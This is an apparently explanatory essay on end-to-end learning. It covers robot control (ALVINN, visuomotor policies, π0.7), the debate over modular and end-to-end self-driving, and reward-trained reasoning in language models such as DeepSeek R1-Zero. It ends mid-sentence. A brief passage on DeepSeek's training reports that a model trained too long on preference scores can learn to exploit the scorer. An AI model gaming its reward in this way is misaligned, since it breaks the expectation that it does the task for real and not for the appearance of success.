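ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989, was a small neural network that steered a van. It received a 30 × 32 pixel camera picture and readings from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct direction. Later versions learned from a few minutes of a person's driving. Because a good driver stays in the lane and never demonstrates how to get back into it, Pomerleau had a program shift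 the recorded pictures sideways and calculate the correct steering for each. The network learned for itself which features of a picture marked the road, but it learned by imitating examples, which Pomerleau had to supplement.

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, tested whether a robot arm performs better when its vision and control are trained together. Their network, which had about 92,000 weights, received camera images and joint readings and set the torque, or turning force, at each of the arm's seven joints 20 times a second. The tasks were to put a coat hanger on a rack, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, hook a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle.

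Ordinary reinforcement learning would have needed far too many trials on a real robot, so Levine and colleagues divided the learning into stages:

1. For each of several positions of the target object, a simple controller learned the task by trial and error. It didn't need a camera because it received the object's exact position.
2. The network learned to produce the same torques from the camera images, without that position.
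3. The controllers adjusted their movements to ones the network could reproduce, and the process repeated.

Each task took between 156 and 288 five-second trials. Training lasted three to four hours, but the robot moved for only about 15 minutes of that time.

This speed depended on a lot of help. During training, the robot usually held the target object in its other hand, which gave the software the object's position. The researchers first trained the vision layers to estimate that position from about 1,000 images. They took the first layer's filters from a network trained to classify photographs. The controllers tried to reduce the distance between points on the gripper and their target positions, so the robot got useful feedback long before it succeeded. The researchers also trained the motor layers alone before training the whole network, because large errors from untrained layers would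 have erased what the vision layers had learned.

Levine and colleagues compared the result with two more modular designs, in which the vision layers stayed fixed after learning to estimate position. One design passed on the estimated position. The other passed on "feature points", the image locations of distinctive spots that the network had learned to find. With the target in new positions, the success rates were:

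| Task | Trained end to end | Fixed vision, feature points | Fixed vision, estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100% | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Toy hammer | 86.7% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| Bottle cap | 83.3% | 58.3% | Not reported |

The estimated position was accurate to about a centimetre, but many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres, so the interface clearly discarded information that the next module needed. However, most of the improvement came from passing on richer information, in the form of feature points. On the three tasks with complete figures, this raised success by 29 to 83 percentage points, and training everything together added another 8 to 13. Training the vision module on more than 1,000 images might also have prevented some of the failures.

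Joint training led the network to place more feature points on the target object and the robot's arm, and fewer on the background. But each task still needed its own network, and the networks performed poorly when the background changed drastically or when clutter touched or covered the target.

### Starting from images and text

To build robots that can handle many tasks and places, developers now start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on a huge number of pictures and texts. They train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The resulting network is called a vision-language-action model.

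A recent example is π0.7, which the American start-up Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It has about five billion weights (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*), and four billion of them started out as Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. The Gemma part receives up to four camera views, a few earlier frames from each, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction.

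A smaller network, the "action expert", takes the larger one's internal activity as input and produces 50 target positions for the arms, which is one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new set. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps. This method can represent several good ways of doing something. If some demonstrators pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a network that averaged their movements might grasp at the air in between.

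Two more networks can guide this one. A planner turns "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator with 14 billion weights then draws what the cameras should see once each step is complete. It draws new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds.

π0.7 is only partly an end-to-end system. Its developers separately trained the image generator, which passes pictures to the main network. They also prevent the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model, which learns from the steadier task of predicting the same movements as tokens. A conventional controller then drives the motors towards the 50 target positions. These positions form a short planned path, which Shibata thought a robot could do without. In this respect, the 2015 arm was closer to his ideal because its network set the torques directly.

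But the divisions are quite different from those in the modular ball-catching arm, whose filter could pass on only a position and a velocity. Text and pictures can describe almost anything in a kitchen, and nobody had to list the objects the robot might meet or write down how to represent a half-folded shirt.

### Imitation, with some reinforcement learning behind it

π0.7 learned by imitation. Its training made recorded movements more likely, given what the robot had seen and the instruction. The recordings included people operating robots by remote control, robots running earlier models, and people doing tasks in first-person video. Material from the web helped the model keep its general knowledge. Ai and colleagues do not report the total number of hours or how much of the data came from reinforcement learning.

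π0.7 used reinforcement learning indirectly, by learning from recordings of specialist models that Physical Intelligence had earlier trained with it to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. The single network matched the specialists' success rates and was faster at some laundry and box-building tasks. When the researchers removed all recordings of robots running earlier models from the training data, performance fell on every task in the comparison. As with Gato, specialists first learned skills through reinforcement learning, and a general agent then learned them by imitation.

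Many of the recordings showed clumsy or failed attempts. Imitating them would normally teach bad habits, so the developers labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they set these labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a short length. In a test with shirts and shorts, a model trained with the labels kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, while a model trained without them could get worse. The method still relies on people to score the recordings, but the same labels suit any task.

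### Unfamiliar homes, tasks and robots

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill, and it followed many more of them correctly than the company's previous models. Across the experiments, success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, they were mostly between 60% and 80%.

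The most striking test was shirt folding with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The laundry recordings used to train π0.7 all came from other robots, mostly a smaller two-armed one. On that robot, people usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 approached from straight above, which suited their shape better, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded shirts with these arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The result shows that the model adapted a skill to a different body. Because the operators had no chance to practise, it doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a trained operator, let alone a person using their own hands.

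Longer new tasks were harder. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot asked to put a sweet potato in an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers then trained the planner on these spoken instructions, and the robot could do the task without a coach. This took no new recordings of movements, but it was intermediate supervision, and the coach had to know the steps.

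It is hard to tell how new such a task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may mostly be recombining skills it has seen, but argue that generalisation requires this. In a separate experiment that supports them, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Variety therefore mattered as well as quantity, as it had in XLand.

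How companies sell these models also indicates how general they are. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload recordings and fine-tune a model for their own robots. The company says this takes much less data than starting from scratch. According to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026), the company still had no revenue that month. It acknowledged that real-world uses "are not easy".

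In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot model, and Blanco (2026) reports that humanoid robots using it succeeded 96% of the time on a Mercedes-Benz line, where they gathered car parts into kits and sorted mixed metal brackets. That is impressive for a real job, but one failure in every 25 attempts would still leave plenty of work for people on a production line.

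### Brooks on touch

Brooks, whose layered robots were an early alternative to functional modules, thinks the companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that videos of human movement will not teach these robots to use their hands as people do.

He begins with the great successes of end-to-end learning, in speech, images and language. In each, he writes, engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form. Speech systems usually cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate it into frequency bands. Vision systems restore the picture's two-dimensional layout and apply convolution. Language models receive text as tokens. People had developed much of this processing to let others hear, see or read something from far away or long afterwards, so they knew which information had to be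 preserved. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

He then describes how much people depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Video of people's hands records none of these sensations, no matter how many hours a company collects.

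Finally, Brooks points out that most projects train robots to map the latest sensor readings directly to the next action. He thinks people instead follow a plan for the task and use touch to adjust it as they go. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The part about touch is the strongest, because training can't recover information that the sensors never supplied. The historical part is weaker, because three successes with carefully prepared inputs don't show that the preparation was necessary. Some of that preparation has also become simpler since then. Many current vision networks, including the one in π0.7, cut a picture into square patches and learn most of the relations between them, with much less built-in structure than convolution.

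Later robots have also done a surprising amount without touch. Brooks cites fifteen household challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as an Olympics for humanoid robots. Three months after the essay, Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved a series of these very difficult tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. In 2026, π0.7 did several tasks of this kind without special fine-tuning. It spread peanut butter and cut the sandwich, turned a shirt the right way out, and drove through a self-closing door. It also peeled vegetables and locked the coffee holder into an espresso machine. Its robots had wrist cameras and simple parallel-jaw grippers, and the network received no touch-sensor data.

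These results count against Brooks's claim if it is read broadly, to mean that learning from vision and movement cannot produce useful skill with objects. They leave his narrower claim mostly intact, since the robots were not humanoids and succeeded partly because the tasks suited a pinching grip. None of the reported tasks required a robot to feel a match turning between its fingers. π0.7 has a planner and some memory of earlier frames, which is a step towards what Brooks recommends.

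Developers are still training robots on video. Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person human video, about 170 years of waking life. The company says performance improves predictably with more of this data. If so, robots can learn more about movement from video than Brooks expected, but they may still need touch for the last few millimetres of a movement.

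Brooks describes a promising way to get that information. In a project from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records its touch sensor readings. A network could learn from these recordings end to end, so Brooks objects to the choice of sensors and data, not to end-to-end learning itself.

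Touch may even strengthen Shibata's case. Levine and colleagues pointed out that an engineer can easily imagine how vision helps a robot locate an object, but that the use of sound is much less obvious. The use of thousands of pressure readings is similarly unclear. If nobody knows which readings matter, engineers can't specify what a touch module should report, and learning has a clear advantage over design.

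### The statistical case for modules in cars

A robot that drops a shirt can try again, but a self-driving car has to go millions of miles without a serious mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that this requirement makes end-to-end learning impractical for driving. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems.

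Their argument starts with testing. If a system fails once in a billion situations, a tester needs on the order of a billion examples to distinguish it from one that fails twice as often. Training such a system probably takes several orders of magnitude more examples.

Modules offer a way round this if an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. Suppose a car will hit the vehicle ahead only if its camera system misses that vehicle, its radar system misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If these events are nearly independent, their probabilities multiply:

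chance of an accident ≤ c³ × P(camera misses) × P(radar misses) × P(dangerous position)

Here c measures how far the events are from being independent, and c = 1 is enough if none of them makes the others more likely. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an example with c = 1.1 and three events, each with a probability of about one in a million, which gives a combined probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, a tester who saw no failures in about 23 million examples could be 99% confident that each event was this rare. Testing the whole system directly would take around a billion billion examples.

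They defend the independence assumption by arguing that a detector should be less likely to miss a vehicle when it is in a dangerous position. Vehicles directly in front of a car are close and easy to see, while odd vehicles that a detector might miss are more often off to the side.

This assumption is plausible, but the whole result depends on it. Suppose that in one situation in ten million, an unusual condition makes all three things go wrong together. Each event could still have a probability of one in a million, so testing the parts separately would not reveal the problem. The true accident rate would be at least one in ten million, about 75 billion times the calculated limit. Measuring how often the parts fail together requires the enormous amounts of data that the argument was meant to avoid.

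The proof also sets aside accidents that happen when every module works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat these as beyond anyone's control, like an exploding tyre, and assume they are extremely rare. Shibata's worry about interfaces applies here, because if the car meets something that none of its modules can describe, each module may do its job correctly and the car may still crash.

The argument actually supports redundancy. The multiplication works for any parts that rarely fail together, whether or not an engineer can say what each part means. Two end-to-end networks with different sensors could meet this condition, if the car had a safe way to act when they disagreed. A single end-to-end network and a separate program that checks its decisions could also meet it.

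Learning the intermediate steps can also take more data than learning the result. Joshi and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which every rule produces the same final output. A learner needs no examples to predict that output, but finding the rule can take arbitrarily many. Driving has milder versions of this problem, since a car can brake for an obstacle without identifying it.

### Tesla, Wayve and Waymo

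The driving companies have since moved towards end-to-end learning in different ways, Tesla most abruptly. In early 2024 it told customers that a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets.

Wayve, a British company, chose end-to-end learning from the start. In 2018, in an experiment very much in the spirit of Shibata's work, its researchers trained a car with one camera to follow a lane on a quiet private road. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over, and it learned the task in less than half an hour. However, following an empty lane is simple, and a safety driver had to prevent accidents. Wayve later trained large networks for ordinary traffic, mainly on recorded driving.

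Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, started with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. In 2024 its researchers published EMMA, an experimental model built on Gemini that planned a path from camera images. By late 2025, Waymo described the system in its taxis as one large model that it could train end to end. That model also produces an explicit description of nearby objects and the road, and a separate layer checks the path it plans. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras.

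The industry has therefore moved towards both end-to-end systems and hybrids. Companies everywhere now rely less on hand-written rules for ordinary driving, which fits Sutton's lesson. But the company with the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel kept explicit intermediate results and an independent check, much as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would advise.

Waymo also has the best safety evidence. In 2025 it reported that in 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is strong evidence that a largely learned system can drive more safely than people. We can learn little from it about end-to-end training in particular, because most of those miles came before the latest design, and the sensors, maps and safety checks all contributed. The distance was too short to compare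 deaths, since American drivers have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

Tesla's figures are harder to interpret because a person was supervising for most of the miles and could prevent a crash. A fair comparison would have to count how often people intervened and estimate what would have happened if they hadn't. In October 2025, American regulators opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

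## Language models: broad competence without a body

The network at the centre of π0.7 started out as a vision-language model, a type of model that grew out of systems trained on text alone. These language models are the most broadly capable machines anyone has built, and their abilities come from a kind of training that Shibata's argument barely considers. Developers first train a large network to predict the next token in text that people wrote, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further, using people's judgements of its answers and, increasingly, rewards for getting things right.

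As of late 2026, the strongest language models can discuss almost any subject in many languages, write and fix large programs, and work for hours on a computer without help. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. No other approach has produced a single system with a comparable range.

### One objective, many abilities

Language models support half of Shibata's argument. Engineers used to process language in stages, with separate programs for splitting up a sentence, working out its grammar and looking up what the words meant. Nobody builds separate parts of a language model for grammar, translation or arithmetic. These abilities form because they help with the single objective of pretraining. Completing "The capital of France is" takes some knowledge of geography, and predicting the last line of a worked sum is easier for a network that can do the sum.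 In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that language had always been "a holdout for symbolic methods", and that nobody had anticipated how well neural networks would use it.

Language models give less support to the other half of the argument. Shibata wanted a network to learn from reward, without a teacher, along the whole path from sensors to motors. A language model in pretraining has no motors, and its only input is usually text (many newer models also take images). The text acts as a teacher because it provides the right answer at every token. It also contains much intermediate supervision, because people write out proofs, recipes and repairs step by step. The two small problems on which end-to-end training failed became learnable once the training included such steps.

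Text consists of symbols that people have already separated from the sights and sounds behind them, and Shibata blamed this separation for the symbol grounding problem. A model that learns only from text is much like Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary. Philosophers can still argue about whether the model's words mean anything to it, but in practice, learning only from text has limited such models far less than Shibata's argument suggests.

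Language models are evidence that broad competence can emerge from training one network, and evidence against the idea that the training has to be reinforcement learning in an agent with a body. They don't show how much of the competence came from the learning and how much from the text they were trained on.

### A reward for the right answer

Thinking was the function that Shibata's group could not get to emerge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an experiment that works as a test of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards without first studying worked solutions chosen for the purpose. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, and training went like this:

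1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the known result or by running the code on test cases. It ignores how the model got there.
3. The program compares each attempt with the other 15 and works out its *advantage*.
4. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely, in small steps.

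The advantage is:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The group average serves the same purpose as the critic in Shibata's experiments. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

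DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and only its most common answer counted. The average human competitor scored much lower.

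The model's answers also grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning. It began to check its results and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. An intermediate version was several lines into solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the beginning.

This comes close to what Shibata and Goto meant by thinking, a chain of rational internal steps that needs no outside trigger. R1-Zero receives nothing from outside between the question and its answer, and its steps are rational at least in the sense that they lead to right answers far more often. Writing the steps down also gets round the problem that had defeated the group's recurrent networks, which had to hold a state firmly and yet leave it at the right moment. A written token stays where it is. The network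 can look it up thousands of tokens later, and moves on simply by writing the next one. (This resembles the route through language that Shibata considered in 2014.)

### What DeepSeek supplied

The designers contributed more than a reward for correct answers. They told the model to think before answering each question, and they gave it a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek built in a place for reasoning, much as Shibata and Goto had built in a "capture" action, and left the model to discover what to do there. The engineers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt after about 8,200 steps, and both the score and the length jumped at that point.

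The largest contribution came from the pretrained model, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that the model had therefore seen a significant amount of written reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select and improve. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Starting from random weights, the network would almost never have produced a readable sentence, let alone a correct proof, so there would have been almost nothing to reward.

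The method also depends on being able to check answers, and R1-Zero was much weaker at writing and open-ended questions. Its reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek fixed much of this in its successor, R1, by starting training with thousands of examples of more readable reasoning. After that stage, the score on an instruction-following test rose from 46.6 to 71.7, but the AIME score fell from 77.9% to 59.0%. Further training raised the AIME score to 79.8%. DeepSeek attributes the fall to the small number of examples, though it also fits Shibata's worry that a teacher can constrain what a network learns.

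For tasks that no simple program can check, DeepSeek trained other networks to score the answers. It used the scores for people's preferences only in the last 400 steps of training, because a model trained on them for longer can learn to exploit the scorer. So the function emerged in subjects where people could write down what counts as success. Vamplew and colleagues had raised this difficulty about reward in general, and R1-Zero does not remove it.

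### Does reward create reasoning or select it?

Three months later, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and compared their pass@*k*, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts.

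An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Base model | After training on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 2% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 2% | 40% |
| Average score with 128 attempts | 92% | 50% |

The trained model scores twenty times better on the usual measure, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model could solve given enough attempts.

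Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On a benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. When a model instead learned from the written solutions of a stronger one, it could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

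A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked the working by hand for the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had solved 25 of them, and in 24 cases at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Luck can hardly explain the result in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests.

Pass@*k* also overstates how useful the base model is in practice, because it relies on someone who already knows the answer to pick out the one correct attempt among 128. A person who needs the answer can't do that. Making a one-in-fifty success reliable is therefore a large practical gain, even if no new ability has appeared.

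It is also hard to tell whether an ability is new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining (2026)* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) examined problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving other problems, which hid the gain in the overall score. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised the overall score above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that RLVR doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. It can't quite show that reward created an ability from nothing, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will still fail all 256 about three times in four.

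*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that I find makes much of the disagreement go away.

If each step of a solution succeeds with some probability, the chance of finishing falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Practice on problems the model can already solve improves the individual steps, which lets it complete longer solutions. The base model could already perform every step of these solutions, but was very unlikely to complete one in any realistic number of attempts.

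Training can also make a model worse at some problems, mainly those that the base model solves only rarely, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). Training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces one of its rare correct attempts, and the model may then never try the correct approach. On problems the model never solves, the advantages are all zero, so it learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model past this limit, and Shibata's group had introduced the multi-room task in stages for much the same reason.

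Researchers who study the networks' internals disagree too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end, alongside many others that training only strengthened. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The two results concern different things inside the network, so they could both be right. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome depends on the model's starting point, because reward sharpens what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

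That seems the most reasonable reading, and it matches the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, in which reward made a rare behaviour the usual one. AlphaZero could start from random play, without human games, because every game ended in a result. A language model needs to learn from human text before its attempts are worth rewarding. So thinking emerged under reward in a network that had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning.

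### Problems that don't fit on paper

Some critics doubt that any amount of text, even with pictures added, can lead to general intelligence. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that a general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Sweeping a floor is a physical task, unlike the board game Othello, which two people can play with only pen and paper because it consists of symbols.

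Spiegel also suspects that language models use a huge collection of rules about symbols, without a model of the world. Researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves and could read the position on the board from its internal activity, which suggests that it had a model of the game. But others found that the network relied on rules such as "if B4 has not appeared before A4, B4 is empty", which do not hold in every game. This is the same kind of shortcut as watching the opponent's paddle in Pong.

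Developers usually train separate parts for text, images and actions and then join them. Spiegel thinks this cuts connections that an agent needs. His preferred alternative, which Shibata would welcome, is one perception system and one action system that learn by interacting with the world, with any specialisation emerging as they learn.

Robots provide the best evidence against Spiegel's prediction that joining language, vision and action is "sure to fail in the near term". π0.7 is a system of the kind he criticises, and it works in unfamiliar kitchens. *AGI is Here*, a forum post, argues the opposite of Spiegel's case. It concedes that Claude and ChatGPT cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributes this more to the software and equipment around the models than to the models themselves.

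π0.7 has since spread the peanut butter and cut the sandwich, which is awkward for both of them. A network that began with text and pictures could do the job, so starting there was no dead end. But it also needed many recordings of robots at work, and the Gemini models without such practice had failed at nearly everything in SIMA 2's games. The missing skill was in the model as well as in the equipment.

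Spiegel's suspicion about rules is harder to test. He allows that the rules may be "incomprehensibly abstract", and rules abstract enough to produce new proofs provide much of what people want from understanding, at least in mathematics. His objection is still strong for physical things such as floors and knots. He also argues that models trained on the finished products of human thought copy our concepts without learning how to form their own, and a proof that uses existing concepts doesn't show otherwise.

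### The case for experience

Sutton objects less to what language models learn than to the fact that they stop learning. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, called for agents that learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from effects in the world. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites the essay for the worry that a model which never interacts with an environment cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge.

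The new theorems are the strongest evidence against a broad version of this worry, because nobody could have copied those proofs from the web. But Silver and Sutton can fairly reply that a model is learning from experience, even without a body, when it makes millions of attempts and learns from a program's checks. Both sides can therefore cite R1-Zero as support. They still disagree about whether human text is a good place to start and whether the learning should ever end.

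Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they rely on human writing, which is finite. His estimate that the skilful use of language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence" is an impression, not a measurement. He and Khurram Javed, his former student, base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, so an agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

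For the same reason, Sutton calls training on artificially generated data "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. Somebody would have to understand the problem well enough to generate the right data, whereas the drone could learn by flying around. When the hosts pointed out that some self-driving cars had learned mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulator and kept correcting it. Brooks had once counted human effort in the same way to argue against Sutton. Javed's question shows that simulation takes a lot of engineering work, but the cars still learned to drive.

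Two of Sutton's other claims are weaker. He argues that no animal learns from correct examples, because nobody can show it how to twitch its muscles. This is probably true of animals, but a person who operates a robot by remote control shows it which movements to make, and π0.7 learned largely from such recordings. Sutton also said that the field has no system that learns a model of the world and plans with it, but MuZero did so in 2019. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself, such as "take a flight to another city". MuZero is not a counterexample to this narrower claim, because it looks ahead one move at a time.

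### Weights that never change

The most important part of Sutton's case is that a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can take in new information as text while people use it, but it forms no lasting new concepts from its work. Javed compares this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing knowledge that had held true all their lives.

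A model can still learn while its weights are fixed. AdA did so within a few trials, and language models do something similar with the text they are given. But AdA's improvement eventually levelled off, and anything like relearning to walk would soon reach the limits of this method. Javed accepts that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, does update its models' weights with data from many users, but he considers this inefficient because one user cannot teach the model something specific.

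Learning from one user at a time is difficult because each new lesson tends to overwrite old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Shibata's group and the SIMA team both ran into it. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and proposes two changes to ordinary training. Each weight would get its own step size:

change in a weight = its own step size × the change that gradient descent suggests

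The network would also learn the step sizes. Most would become tiny, which protects old knowledge, and a few would stay large where there is something to learn. The second change is to keep adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training starts with a random variety of units and gradually uses it up, and adding new units restores the variety the network needs for later learning. Sutton and his colleagues published a method of this kind, continual backpropagation, in *Nature*. Javed says one could not simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the model would have to learn how to learn from the start. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work at that scale.

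### Engineers in the loop

Dupoux and his colleagues also complain that a language model does not direct its own learning. A toddler with a new toy may handle it at random, watch another child, listen to an adult or imagine what to do with it, and chooses among these without help. For a language model, engineers collect and filter the data, decide the order of the training stages and design a reward for each. Dupoux and his colleagues say that learning has been "outsourced" to human experts, who have to step in again when the world changes.

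This accurately describes how DeepSeek made R1, alternating between training on examples and training with rewards. It is also a problem for Shibata's argument, because Shibata wanted people to leave as much as possible to learning, and here the most capable learners depend on large teams of people.

But parts of this work are already automated, such as choosing tasks in XLand and scoring attempts in SIMA 2. Companies also use language models to write a growing share of the code for building successor models. People still choose the overall aim and the method, but they do much less of the work than the comparison to an assembly line suggests.

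The proposed alternative has three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M switches between them. Observation would give System B compact descriptions of the world, so that it needs fewer trials, and action would help System A tell causes from coincidences. An outer process modelled on evolution would shape the starting state of all three, much like Zador's two nested loops. The division is sensible, but somebody has to design it, and it brings back separate functional parts in a proposal meant to make learning autonomous. Dupoux and colleagues offer it as a roadmap and have not built it.

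### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each left their previous employers to act on their argument for learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer and says it wants to build "superlearners". In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, in a round that Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes as Europe's largest ever seed investment.

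In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as having "grand ambitions and no product". In September the company added six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Investors have paid for Silver's record and his idea, but there are no published results yet by which to judge the idea.

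The hard part will be finding a substitute for the games AlphaZero played, which had exact rules and clear results. A superlearner needs a world rich enough to require general intelligence and a reward that does not run out or mislead it. $1.1 billion buys a lot of computing power, but it does not solve this problem. Clune thought the environments would be the hardest part.

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, when they left Keen Technologies, a company founded by the programmer John Carmack. Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. According to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols,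 2026), its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. That restriction is demanding, since DQN's scores fell when researchers switched off its replay memory.

Sutton had outlined the design at a conference in 2025. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps by which the agent forms its own abstractions. A household robot might go through them like this:

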